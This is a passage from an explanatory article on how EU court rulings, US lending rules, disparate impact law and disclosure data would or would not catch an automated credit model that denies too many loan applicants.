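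The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that people would otherwise have no effective protection, because the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated and the bureau could say it hadn't decided anything. The ruling stops a vendor and a lender from blaming each other in this way, but it has less effect if the lender's staff really weigh the score against other evidence.

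The second ruling, in February 2025, concerned how much explanation a person can demand. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result, and that a complex formula was not enough. Telling her how far a change in her data would have changed the result might be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides what the customer may see.

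That kind of explanation would quickly expose a model that denies everyone, because the lender would have to say that no change in the data would have led to an approval. A model that is merely too strict would go undetected, because the lender could truthfully say that the applicant needed another five years of credit history.

### Would any rule catch too many denials spread equally?

The table shows how each set of rules would apply to model B, which approves 5% of applicants in both the larger and the smaller group.

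| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Would it catch model B? |
|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 | In use, mainly for large banks | Only if the bank counts its lost profit; no penalty for ignoring the guidance |
| OCC framework | In use by examiners, mainly for generative and agentic AI | It might prompt questions, but sets no standard |
| ECOA denial notices | In force | Only if the stated reasons are false |
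| ECOA discrimination rules | Limited to intentional discrimination since July | No |
| Fair Housing Act and some state laws | Still allow disparate impact claims | No, because approval rates are equal |
| Colorado's law | Applies from January 2027 | No, but each denied applicant can ask for a review |
| EU AI Act | High-risk duties postponed to December 2027 | Perhaps, if its accuracy or risk controls are inadequate |
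| GDPR | In force | No, but each denied applicant may be able to contest the decision |

An individual's right to challenge a decision is a weak defense against a fault that affects many decisions. Thousands of people would have to suspect a mistake and ask for a review, and each reviewer might see only that the threshold was applied correctly. Australia's Robodebt scheme continued for years even as people won individual appeals.

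The GDPR's preamble goes somewhat further, advising organizations that profile people to use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures and keep the risk of errors low. A regulator could argue that a model that can't distinguish between applicants does neither. But the preamble isn't binding by itself, and model B does rank applicants, although its threshold is very low.

In practice, a very strict lender would rarely approve every group at the same rate. Suppose two groups' credit scores follow bell curves with the same spread, and one group's average is a quarter of a standard deviation lower. If the lender approves 73% of the first group, it will approve about 64% of the second, a ratio of 0.88. If it raises the minimum score until it approves only 5.5% of the first group, it will approve about 3.2% of the second, and the ratio falls to 0.59. A disparate impact test with the usual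 0.80 cut-off would flag only the second policy. The lender would then have to justify a minimum score that had lost it both money and borrowers.

Disparate impact law therefore gave applicants some indirect protection against excessive denials, including applicants in the group with the higher scores. Since July, lenders have faced less legal pressure to avoid such denials on car loans, credit cards and personal loans, except from states that still apply the doctrine.

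The Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 more directly addresses too little lending. Examiners assess whether a bank helps meet the credit needs of its local communities, including poorer neighborhoods. Blattner and Nelson found that banks lend more just before these examinations, which suggests that banks respond to the act. But the act doesn't cover lenders that aren't banks, and a poor rating matters mainly when a bank wants approval to merge or expand.

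Other rules push lenders towards denial. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, due to apply from November 20, 2026, allows a loan only if the assessment shows that the borrower is likely to repay. A lender that refuses too many people can easily meet this main requirement. However, the directive also gives people assessed by an automated system the right to an explanation and a human review. It is meant to prevent over-indebtedness, which supervisors also have good reason to worry about, since bad loans can ruin borrowers and banks.

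There is a reasonable case for leaving the number of denials to the market only if competing lenders reach different decisions. Nobody has a general right to a loan, and a lender that turns away good borrowers would then lose them to its competitors. But in the mortgage applications Han examined, two systems handled most automated decisions, so an applicant whom one lender wrongly denies may also be denied by the next.

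Supervisors could notice a sudden fall in mortgage approvals without any new law. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires most American mortgage lenders to report their applications and decisions, and the OCC already searches those data for disparate treatment. The same data would show approvals dropping from 70% to 5%. But most lenders report only once a year, and the data wouldn't include the personal loans in the vendor example.
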